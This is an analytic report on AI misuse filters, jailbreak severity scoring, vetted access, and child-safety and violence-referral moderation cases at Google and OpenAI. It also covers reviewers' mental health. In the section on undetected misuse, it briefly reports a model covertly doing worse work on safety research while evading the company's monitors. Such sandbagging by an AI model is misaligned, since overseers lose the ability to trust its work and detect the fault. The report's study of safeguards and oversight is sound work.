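A false positive in a security filter can also weaken security, because when the filter blocks a defender, a flaw may stay open until an attacker finds it. A child-safety filter that blocks an innocent user harms that user but rarely makes children less safe. A company that counts only the annoyance to the user will set its security filter's blocking threshold too low.

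The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained to block the technique described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

The 99% is the classifier's recall for one known technique that it was built to catch, so it is a poor guide to how well the classifier would catch the next one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also notes that Anthropic admitted the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, though that number would be more useful than the 99%. If a service handled 100 million coding requests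 a day, an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the share flagged would mean 100,000 more interruptions a day.

By Anthropic's own account, it made the filter stricter for ordinary programmers to stop something that was hardly dangerous. Its best model had been offline for almost three weeks because of one publicized miss, while thousands of false alarms had led only to complaints. Platforms that report too much to the CyberTipline respond to similar incentives.

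### How bad is a given jailbreak?

Part of the problem in June was that the government and the company had no common way to describe how severe the finding was. Anthropic then published a more detailed account of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block, along with a draft severity scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
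|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until the company can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Generally allow, though the safety margin blocks a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying security logs | Allow |

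The second category includes much of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic accepts that a legitimate test differs from an attack only in who is doing the work and with whose permission. The classifier usually lacks this information, so it blocks legitimate tests as well as attacks.

The severity scale runs from 0 to 4. Reviewers score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could learn of it. They add the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak provides nothing beyond existing tools, they stop and rate it 0.

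Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

On this scale, Amazon's finding would probably score 0 as well, because weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic has an interest in that result and drafted the scale after the shutdown, although it is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale will be more convincing if outside reviewers assign the scores.

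An abuse image doesn't become less harmful when thousands of people have it, and each new copy can hurt the victim again, so hash lists keep growing. Some of the help that AI companies block does become less harmful once the capability is common, and a company can reasonably stop blocking a task once every scanner can do it. That reasoning is easy to abuse, because if each company may relax its filters as soon as a competitor's model offers the same help, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

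### The August change to the biology filters

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the broad biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and clinicians could get more help.

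By this figure, if the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests in the test, the new one flagged 150. If Anthropic was right to let the other 850 through, at least 85% of the old classifier's flags were false positives, so its precision was at most 15%. It may have been much lower, since some of the remaining 150 requests were probably harmless too.

The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier is as safe as the old one, because switching the filter off would cut fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate. OpenAI reported more about its new image classifier, estimating both the drop in flags and the number of abusive images the classifier would still find. The equivalent for biology would be the share of dangerous requests, including disguised ones, that each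 classifier catches on the same test set.

A lower fallback rate on live traffic would have been harder to interpret than this test. The rate could have fallen without any change to the classifier, because biologists who had given up on Fable 5 would no longer have triggered the filter.

Flagged biology requests now went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one used at launch. A better fallback model gives more help to legitimate users flagged by mistake, but also to malicious users flagged correctly. The company therefore has to choose a fallback model whose help it would be willing to give to anyone who asks. Opus 5 has its own two-stage filter and, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, passes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does.

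Anthropic continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design on Fable 5, and acknowledged that the model was therefore still unusable for professional biology and drug development.

### Access for vetted users

Anthropic checks who professionals are and then relaxes the filters for them. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. At first, only members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies that defend important software and infrastructure, could use it. After the June shutdown, the government approved its return to a set of US organizations four days before lifting the controls altogether.

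Biologists got access more slowly. At launch, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a version with the cybersecurity filters but without the biology and chemistry filters. In August, biologists and chemists were still limited to the weaker Opus models, although Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a program it was developing with the US government. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers several models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards.

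Separate permissions for each field are sensible. A vaccine researcher does not need to write exploits, and a thief who steals the researcher's account gains only one kind of dangerous help.

Vetting lowers the prevalence of malicious users, which no classifier can do. Suppose 1 in 100,000 people who want unrestricted biology help is malicious, and the checks admit half of the legitimate applicants but only 1% of the malicious ones. Among approved users, 1 in 5 million would then be malicious. Hardly any real program could measure its success this well. The checks in this example also exclude half of the legitimate applicants. Small laboratories and researchers abroad may find it hardest to prove who they are.

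A person's profession also doesn't guarantee good intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic published a threat report with five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company cut off one group of researchers after their behavior raised alarms. A check that asked only whether the applicant was a real scientist could have approved these people. The check also has to cover the project and the institution, and monitoring has to continue after approval.

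Gounder points out that Anthropic blocked these users voluntarily, since no law required it to. Five cases have been published, but the total number of similar cases is unknown, so the company may have caught nearly all of them or only a small fraction.

### The November pause

In June, Anthropic considered holding Fable 5 back until it had better filters, but released it with very broad filters because waiting would have delayed users' access by weeks or months. In November, the company decided to pause general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, as its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

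News coverage of the same essay focused on a different step. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with the company's decision to delay training its next model. The release pause matters more for misuse monitoring because it makes the quality of a filter a condition for selling the product.

Amodei claims that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it. Events since June support part of Amodei's claim, because Anthropic made its biology filter much less disruptive in two months. But they don't settle whether filters can keep up with more capable models, and the pause suggests that Anthropic had doubts.

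A pause also needs a clear end point. "Until the filters improve" could mean fewer false positives, better resistance to jailbreaks or both, and a company under commercial pressure could choose whichever is easiest to show. Outsiders could hold the company to its commitment if it named the tests and required results in advance.

### Bans and warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI relies more visibly on action against accounts. It bans users over CSAM and publishes threat reports about groups whose accounts it has closed for other kinds of misuse. It also says it has trained ChatGPT to recognize risks that emerge only over a long conversation or several conversations.

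Other companies can learn what to look for from a threat report, but it includes only cases that someone noticed, investigated and thought worth publishing. If one report describes ten groups and the next describes twenty, misuse may have doubled, or OpenAI may have hired more investigators. Counts of banned accounts have the same weakness. They also don't show whether banned users opened new accounts or moved to a service with no monitoring.

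In November 2026, OpenAI added a milder child safety measure that lets ChatGPT show a warning with a 24-hour pause. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the aim as interrupting harmful behavior and pointing people toward help. The warning does not replace legally required reports to NCMEC, but it may reach people before they commit a crime.

There is trial evidence that such messages change behavior. Jeremy Prichard and colleagues at the University of Tasmania set up a decoy website with an advertisement for pornography described as "barely legal". They randomly assigned people who clicked on it either to see a warning or to go straight to the entry page. Those who saw a warning were less likely to try to enter.

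The pornography site Pornhub later showed British users a warning and a chatbot when they searched for terms linked to child abuse. Researchers found that these searches fell while the system was running. This evidence has the advantage of coming from a real service instead of a decoy site. But the study had no randomized comparison group, so other changes during the same period may have contributed to the decline.

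Both studies measured what people did on one website. Someone who gives up there may continue elsewhere, and the decoy advertisement didn't offer CSAM, so committed offenders may respond differently. Still, a message costs very little, and a company can show it without being certain about the user. It could be worth showing even if only a small share of people stop.

OpenAI could learn more by randomly giving flagged users different warning messages, or pauses of different lengths, and comparing how many try again. Everyone would still get a warning, so no group would go without protection. The company would also have to count attempts from any new accounts it could link to these users, because otherwise a message that merely drove them to register again would look like a success.

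The same approach might work for other misuse. A curious teenager who asks for help breaking into a school's computers may stop after a warning about the law. A state-backed group would not stop, and it would learn from the warning that the company had noticed. A company may therefore have good reason to delay the warning during a serious investigation, provided it blocks the dangerous help in the meantime.

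### Misuse that nobody noticed

Nearly all of these records begin with a flag, a complaint or an outside report, so they leave out users whose requests looked ordinary and who got what they wanted. In child protection, a victim or a parent sometimes comes forward later, or police find the material on a suspect's computer and can trace which service missed it. AI companies have fewer chances to discover what they missed. An attack that an AI model helped with may leave no sign of the model's involvement, and a failed weapons project may never come to light.

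Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, which offers a partial remedy. The company can run a newly trained, better classifier over the stored conversations and have reviewers check what the old one let through. As with running two classifiers side by side, this gives only a minimum number of misses. It also covers only the past month, so a patient attacker's earlier requests may already be gone. Another drawback is that Anthropic has to store the conversations of many innocent people, though it says it logs all human access to this data and doesn't use it to train models.

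Filters that look for bad users can also miss a fault in the model. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly failed to detect one of its models covertly doing worse work on some safety research. Child protection has no precedent for monitoring the product itself, which here is the model.

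## Cases of wrong accusations and warnings not passed on

After a system flags content, someone has to decide what to do about the user, and they may report an innocent person or fail to warn the police about a dangerous one. Google reported two fathers over photographs they had taken for their children's doctors. OpenAI banned a user over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police, and about eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

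### Photographs for the doctor

In February 2021 a San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment, and the doctor used them to diagnose the problem and prescribe antibiotics. Mark's phone had copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier for previously unknown abuse images flagged them. Google disabled his account two days after he took the photos, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022).

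A Google moderator would have looked at the photos before the company acted. The Times reporter, Kashmir Hill, also saw them and found the flag understandable because they were explicit. The nurse's request and the appointment made them innocent, but the photos showed neither. Google had consulted pediatricians so that its reviewers could recognize medical conditions, but its head of child safety operations said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness. That proved little, because Mark had photographed a swelling.

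Google then searched the rest of the account and found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. A reviewer who already suspected Mark could easily have taken a second ambiguous item as confirmation.

Within a week of the photos, the San Francisco police had a warrant for everything in the account, including Mark's searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He tried to contact Mark but couldn't, because Mark's email address and phone number, both provided by Google, no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December.

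Mark had lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. Without his old phone number and email address, he couldn't receive the security codes for many of his other accounts. Google rejected his first appeal within days and gave no reason. He appealed again with the police report, but that made no difference, and Google later told him it was deleting the account permanently. He considered suing but decided it wasn't worth the $7,000 it might cost.

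Cassio, a father in Houston, had a similar experience a day after Mark's troubles began. He had photographed his son at a pediatrician's request, and he lost his email account while he was buying a house. A detective quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the pediatrician, but Google didn't restore his account and stood by its decisions in both cases. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that Hill later said neither father had recovered his account, though one retrieved some data from the copy Google had given the police.

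NCMEC said it alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021, and the two boys were among them. Wrong accusations can therefore inflate the figures that people cite as evidence that scanning works.

### Why the appeals failed

Google's reviewers had to decide whether the pictures fit a definition, while the police had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. This difference may be why Mark's police report didn't help him. A reviewer applying the same rule to the same photos would probably reach the same conclusion.

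The law professor Carissa Byrne Hessick agreed with the police that medical photos don't qualify as abuse material, because people take them for nonsexual reasons. On that view, Google should have considered a picture's purpose from the start. Even a reviewer who disagreed could have decided what to do about the account separately from the report. The law required only the report, and Google chose to keep the account closed after the police had cleared its owner.

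Google has since changed its process. Jasper promised in October 2022 that users could support an appeal with documents from the police or independent professionals. Google now says it may look at the surrounding content and other account data, and may warn the user or restrict access to some products instead of closing the account. Users can appeal twice, adding information the second time. These rules would have given Mark a better chance, although we can't tell from them how reviewers decide real cases.

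Later cases give some reason for doubt. According to an extract from Hill's follow-up, *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), a mother in Colorado lost her Google account because her nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. She got the account back four months later, after The Times raised the case with Google.

404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes a different kind of error. Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used set of AI training images to his Google storage without knowing that it contained CSAM. Google correctly flagged the material but wrongly treated Russo as an offender, an error that a more accurate classifier wouldn't have prevented. Russo reported the dataset to a child safety organization, which led to its removal, but he still couldn't use his accounts for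 months.

Instagram users have reported similar problems. More than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about bans by Meta, many for supposedly breaking its child exploitation rules. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that the users it interviewed never learned which post had led to their ban, so they couldn't explain it. Meta banned one former teacher in May and, as the BBC understands it, a human moderator upheld the decision in June. Meta apologized and restored the account in July, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about the case. Meta often reversed bans after a journalist contacted it, which suggests that it had not reviewed them carefully on appeal.

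These cases show what harms are possible, but not how often they occur. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. If one closure in 100,000 was wrong, about three innocent people lost their accounts that year; if one in 100 was, about 2,700 did. Finding two such people is compatible with either rate, particularly since few people want to tell a newspaper that a company has accused them of this.

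### The account OpenAI banned

Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's abuse detection identified the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

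OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The site Seek Your Sounds reported that OpenAI avoids enforcing such rules too widely, which the company explained was partly because a visit from the police can be distressing.

Some OpenAI staff may have disagreed with the decision. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim two employees who reviewed the account thought the user was a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. The headline of The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) is consistent with this claim, but no court has yet ruled on it.

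On February 10, 2026, the user, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company had made its criteria more flexible because a dangerous user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary dated the work on these criteria to "several months ago", so at least part of it seems to have come before the shooting. If OpenAI had reviewed its old bans under the new criteria, it might have alerted the police in time. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged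 for safety reasons* reports that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, later asked for this kind of review of a year of flagged messages.

A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police would have had about eight months to act, but their options would have depended on what the messages contained and what else they knew about her.

### Investigations and lawsuits

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. According to British Columbia's government, company staff attended a previously planned meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack without mentioning the account, and asked for an RCMP contact a day later. OpenAI has since promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

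Canada's justice minister threatened legislation if OpenAI didn't change its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, how the attacker got her weapons, and what mental health care was available, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

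Much of the dispute since then has been over access to the conversations. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

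In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting. It argues it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution's free speech guarantee protects conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

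On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the chat logs to be released on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She did not rule on liability. Conversations about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. Sealing them is sensible, but they may also be the best evidence of whether OpenAI's reviewers could have seen that the shooter had the means to attack.

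### Hindsight and the missing conversations

Investigators search for warnings after they know who the attacker is, while a reviewer who sees a warning beforehand has to guess whether an attack will follow. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom five will commit an attack, and four of those five are flagged for something they write. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the other users, such as novelists and angry teenagers, are flagged for writing something similar. The company then has 10,004 flagged users. Although 80% of the attackers gave a warning, a reviewer who opens one of the flagged accounts has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of reading an attacker's words.

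The 10,000 harmless users never appear in the news because nothing happened. If OpenAI had sent the police to all of them, some might have gone through what Mark did. Before the shooting, public pressure was against reporting users. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer threatening conversations to the police, many people were furious, as Noor Al-Sibai described on the news site Futurism.

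Hindsight distorts the Google cases in the opposite way. The reports look foolish because we now know the fathers were innocent. The moderator knew only that somebody had uploaded explicit pictures of a small child, and dismissing every such picture as medical would sometimes leave a child with an abuser.

The argument that OpenAI's decision looks wrong only in hindsight has limits, though. If the plaintiffs are right, two people had read the account and singled it out, which is much stronger evidence than an automated flag. If reviewers recommended calling the police about only 50 of the 10,004 users, and three of those 50 were future attackers, about one recommendation in 17 would be right, and many people would want the police to hear about all 50. To judge OpenAI's decision fairly, we would need to know how often its reviewers recommended a referral, how often the company overruled them,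 and what those users went on to do.

### Separate thresholds for separate consequences

Blocking an answer, closing an account and calling the police have such different consequences that each needs its own threshold. The Google cases are good evidence for this, because one judgment about a few photos led both to a police report and to a father losing his Google account and its contents. The Tumbler Ridge case complicates the lesson, because OpenAI already had separate thresholds for banning and reporting and had sent the case to human reviewers. However, its test for reporting a user to the police relied on signs of planning that a user may never put in writing.

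The thresholds also shouldn't be three points on a single scale of suspicion, because each action depends on a different question.

| Action | What the company should establish first | How it could correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Block an answer | The answer could do serious harm, whoever is asking | Let the user complain, and review samples of blocked requests |
| Restrict or close an account | The user knowingly broke a serious rule, judged in context | Identify the item, keep the data, and give the appeal to a new reviewer |
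| Report to the police | The law requires it, or there is a specific reason to fear for someone's safety | Get a second opinion on borderline cases, and tell the police if an appeal succeeds |

A user's messages might justify a report without justifying a ban. For example, a frightened teenager who writes that a friend is about to hurt someone has broken no rule. A ban can also make a dangerous user harder to monitor, as happened when the Tumbler Ridge attacker moved to a second account. A company that bans someone for violence should at least consider how the ban will limit its ability to monitor them.

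If a company tells users which item led to a ban, a real offender could destroy evidence, but the company can delay the explanation while the police investigate. Keeping the data does less harm than deleting it by mistake. The company could restore access to email and contacts as soon as the police close the case, even if it never returns the disputed images.

An appeal can correct a wrong accusation, but not a failure to pass on a warning. Mark could object because he knew that Google had accused him, whereas nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI had considered calling the police. A decision not to report therefore needs a check inside the company. If a reviewer recommends a referral and a manager disagrees, an outside expert could make the final decision, and the company could reopen such cases whenever its criteria change. OpenAI says that mental health and behavioral experts now help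 it assess difficult cases, which partly meets this need.

### Fiction, distress and intent

This approach is harder to apply to conversations than to photographs. The detective in Houston could settle Cassio's case by reading his messages with the pediatrician, because the question was about something that had already happened. A reviewer who reads about a planned shooting has to predict what the user will do, and the user may not have decided yet.

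The same words can come from someone writing a thriller, someone in despair and someone preparing an attack. The Canadian Press, summarizing a Mother Jones article, reports that the attacker presented mass shootings to ChatGPT as fictional or hypothetical. If so, a reviewer can't treat a fictional setting as proof of innocence. Treating it as suspicious would be worse, because many people write violent fiction and hardly any of them attack anyone.

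CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that OpenAI directs suicidal users to crisis lines without automatically involving the police, and handles users who threaten others differently. Some users belong in both groups. According to Corley's ruling, the attacker told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health. Sending police to a user like that might prevent a killing, but it might also frighten a child who needs a doctor.

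More context would help a reviewer with some of these cases. An account's history may show whether a story has characters and a plot, or whether the user has begun asking about a real school and weapons they own. An earlier ban for violence is also relevant, if the company can link the accounts. Reading that history invades the user's privacy, so a company should do it only after something specific has raised concern.

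Under its looser criteria, OpenAI should report more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker to the police, but it will almost certainly report more harmless users too. OpenAI could publish how many violence referrals it makes and how many the police considered serious, which would help show whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* already gives the number of its CyberTipline reports, which was 126,597 in the first half of 2026.

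Unlike a photo scanner, a chatbot can also ask the user what is going on. A novelist can explain the plot, and a teenager in trouble may accept help if asked kindly. A user can lie, so a reassuring answer shouldn't cancel other evidence, but the reviewer would still have more information than Google's moderator had when reviewing Mark's photos.

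## Studies of the people who review flagged material

Employees reviewing flagged material judged Mark's photos and the Tumbler Ridge account. Some researchers have studied how such reviewers, and the police officers who receive their reports, decide which cases to pursue. Others have measured how the work affects their health.

### Why officers can't tell which report matters

The best evidence on how people choose between cases is the 2024 Stanford study by Grossman and colleagues. Their 66 interviewees included 15 current and former platform employees, eight NCMEC employees, 13 police officers and seven lawyers. When one group criticized another, the researchers raised the criticism with the second group. They also spent three days at NCMEC, where they watched an analyst process reports.

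The central finding is that the most important reports can look like any others. In one case, a report about a single uploaded image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. One detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, about eight or nine per working day, and may need several subpoenas to find out which police force should handle a case. Estimates of the share of reports that end in an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%.

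The study identifies several causes. Companies leave important report fields blank or fill them with less useful data, such as the IP address a user logged in from instead of the one they uploaded the image from. In 40% of the actionable reports with attachments that regional task forces received in 2023, the company had not marked any file as viewed or public, so officers generally sought a warrant before opening the files.

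Company staff also leave their suspicions out of reports. One officer worked out from a list of password changes that someone had probably hacked an account, and wished the company had said so. But a former police officer who worked for a platform told the researchers that a wrong guess in a report could ruin a prosecution.

Reports about the same person can also go to different reviewers. Belgian police received more than 500 reports about a single offender within five months. NCMEC's automatic matching found only exact matches, so it missed a banned user who returned with one digit changed in the username. NCMEC had also commissioned software to check whether a suspect's internet address appeared on file-sharing networks known for CSAM, which would have helped officers choose between two reports that each contained a single image. The software was ready in 2020, but NCMEC still hadn't connected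 it when the researchers visited. NCMEC had few engineers, and technology companies kept hiring its staff away.

*Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) lists some improvements made in the first 100 days after the study. Companies must now keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days, which helps because officers often reached a report after the company had deleted the evidence. The Tech Coalition also opened a free reporting guide to companies that aren't members, which may improve reports from small companies. Even with these changes, an officer with 2,000 reports still has to guess which to open first.

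### Interviews with AI companies

For *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), Stanford researchers interviewed another 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025, this time about AI-generated CSAM. Only eight worked for online platforms, a category that included AI companies, so the study is better at revealing problems than at showing how common they are.

Companies often left the CyberTipline's "Generative AI" box unticked, partly because they didn't systematically check whether the CSAM they found was AI-generated. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* adds that frontline staff thought such material was still rare on their platforms. They formed that impression before the sharp increase the IWF reported in 2026.

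Staff had reasons not to look more closely at whether an image was AI-generated. Pfefferkorn's Techdirt article *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) explains that making this decision takes a moderator extra time, and that interviewees found AI-generated material more violent or extreme than the rest, with one describing "images out of nightmares". A mistake could also be serious, because if a company labeled an image of a real child as AI, an officer might set the report aside. One company that did label AI-generated images still made the decision manually.

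Legal limits on who may handle the material also slow down the people who build detection tools. Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that when one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorized to store and view CSAM. The limits do spare the engineers from seeing the images.

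### How much harm the work does

Long-term studies of moderators are scarce. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) therefore draws on research on emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers, who have higher risks of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) symptoms and of distress from exposure to other people's trauma.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to give moderators a clinical interview. The researchers first surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds had handled content showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. They reported an average of 13 unwanted memories of work in the previous two weeks. On questionnaires, 26% scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD and 48.5% scored above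 the cutoff for depression. The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 47.8%, which covers only the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma.

The researchers then compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labeled data or provided technical support and didn't expect to see distressing content. Both groups filled in the questionnaires and spoke to a trained clinical interviewer.

| Measure | Moderators | Comparison group |
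|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| PTSD, by clinical interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Probable alcohol misuse | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The two PTSD figures for moderators come from the same 19 people. Five scored above the questionnaire's cutoff, and one met the criteria for PTSD when interviewed. Questionnaires can pick up distress that has other causes, as suggested by the 15.4% of the comparison group who also scored above the cutoff. News stories saying that a quarter or half of moderators have PTSD therefore probably overstate the rate. But one diagnosis among 19 people is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 26%.

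The interviews still showed that the moderators were worse off than the comparison group. Current mood disorders were about eight times as common among the moderators, though the groups were small enough that this means roughly six moderators and one person in the comparison group. Depression may account for more of the harm than PTSD, although public discussion focuses on trauma.

These samples are all volunteers. People in distress may be more willing to take part, which would make the rates too high. But Gauthier and colleagues accepted only people who were still doing the job and had done it for at least three months. That excluded anyone who had quit because of it, which would make the rates too low. A larger sample doesn't solve this. *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023) covered 500 American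 investigators, forensic examiners and others, but they too had chosen to answer an anonymous online questionnaire.

For *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, Denk-Florea, Gancz and colleagues (2020) interviewed 22 staff of one English police organization. The staff reacted most strongly to violence, to victims' visible emotions and to material that reminded them of their own lives. These reactions faded with time, but some people still developed psychological symptoms, so a reviewer who seems used to the work may still be unwell.

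### Does longer exposure make it worse?

Companies often limit the hours a reviewer spends on disturbing material, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In the international survey by Gauthier and colleagues, hours of exposure per day did not significantly predict PTSD or depression. Negative thoughts, stress and avoidant coping, such as drinking to forget, predicted them much better.

This doesn't show that longer hours are harmless. The analysis held constant how many unwanted memories people had and how much these upset them. If longer hours cause more of these memories, and the memories cause PTSD, holding them constant would have removed much of the effect of hours. Some of the strong predictors are also close to being symptoms. A person who often thinks "I am a failure" will score high on a depression questionnaire almost by definition.

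*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, another survey, did find that moderators who saw content they found distressing every day had significantly more psychological distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. Those who saw it weekly or monthly barely differed from those who saw it even less. That pattern would favor giving reviewers whole days away from the worst queues over cutting an hour from each shift. However, people who are already unwell may find more of the same content distressing, so the cause could run the other way.

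### A settlement and a canceled contract

In 2018 Selena Scola, who had moderated content for Facebook through a contractor, sued the company, saying the work had given her PTSD. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to settle the case for $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former moderators in four US states, an average of less than $5,000 each before legal fees. Each moderator was to receive at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook also agreed to provide more counseling and to give moderators tools that mute sound and show videos in black and white. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the work had caused the illnesses.

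The harm can begin before a filter is in use. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had paid Sama, an outsourcing company, to have workers in Kenya label text, some of it describing child sexual abuse, to train a filter for toxic content. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and several told the magazine that the work had scarred them. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early, and later stopped all work with sensitive content. Four former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament in 2023 to investigate. The filter protects ChatGPT's users from similar text, but building it exposed workers with little bargaining power to that text.

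### What protects reviewers

Blurring has some experimental support. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites an earlier tool that showed moderators a blurred image and let them reveal only the parts they needed, which reduced their distress. *HateBuffer* applies the idea to text by altering hateful wording. Altering the wording of AI conversations would be risky, because whether a request is dangerous may depend on its exact wording.

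Showing images in black and white is easy, and Grossman and colleagues mention it as one way to reduce harm, though they didn't test it. But it can also hide evidence. Google's reviewers looked for a rash or redness in Mark's photos, and redness doesn't show in black and white, so reviewers should be able to turn the color back on.

Stopping a video early also protects reviewers, and moderators at one platform stop as soon as they recognize CSAM. But the CyberTipline form has a box for whether the company viewed the entire file, so the platform leaves it empty, which can delay the police. A box for "viewed enough to confirm" would let the platform report what the moderator did, although courts would still have to accept it.

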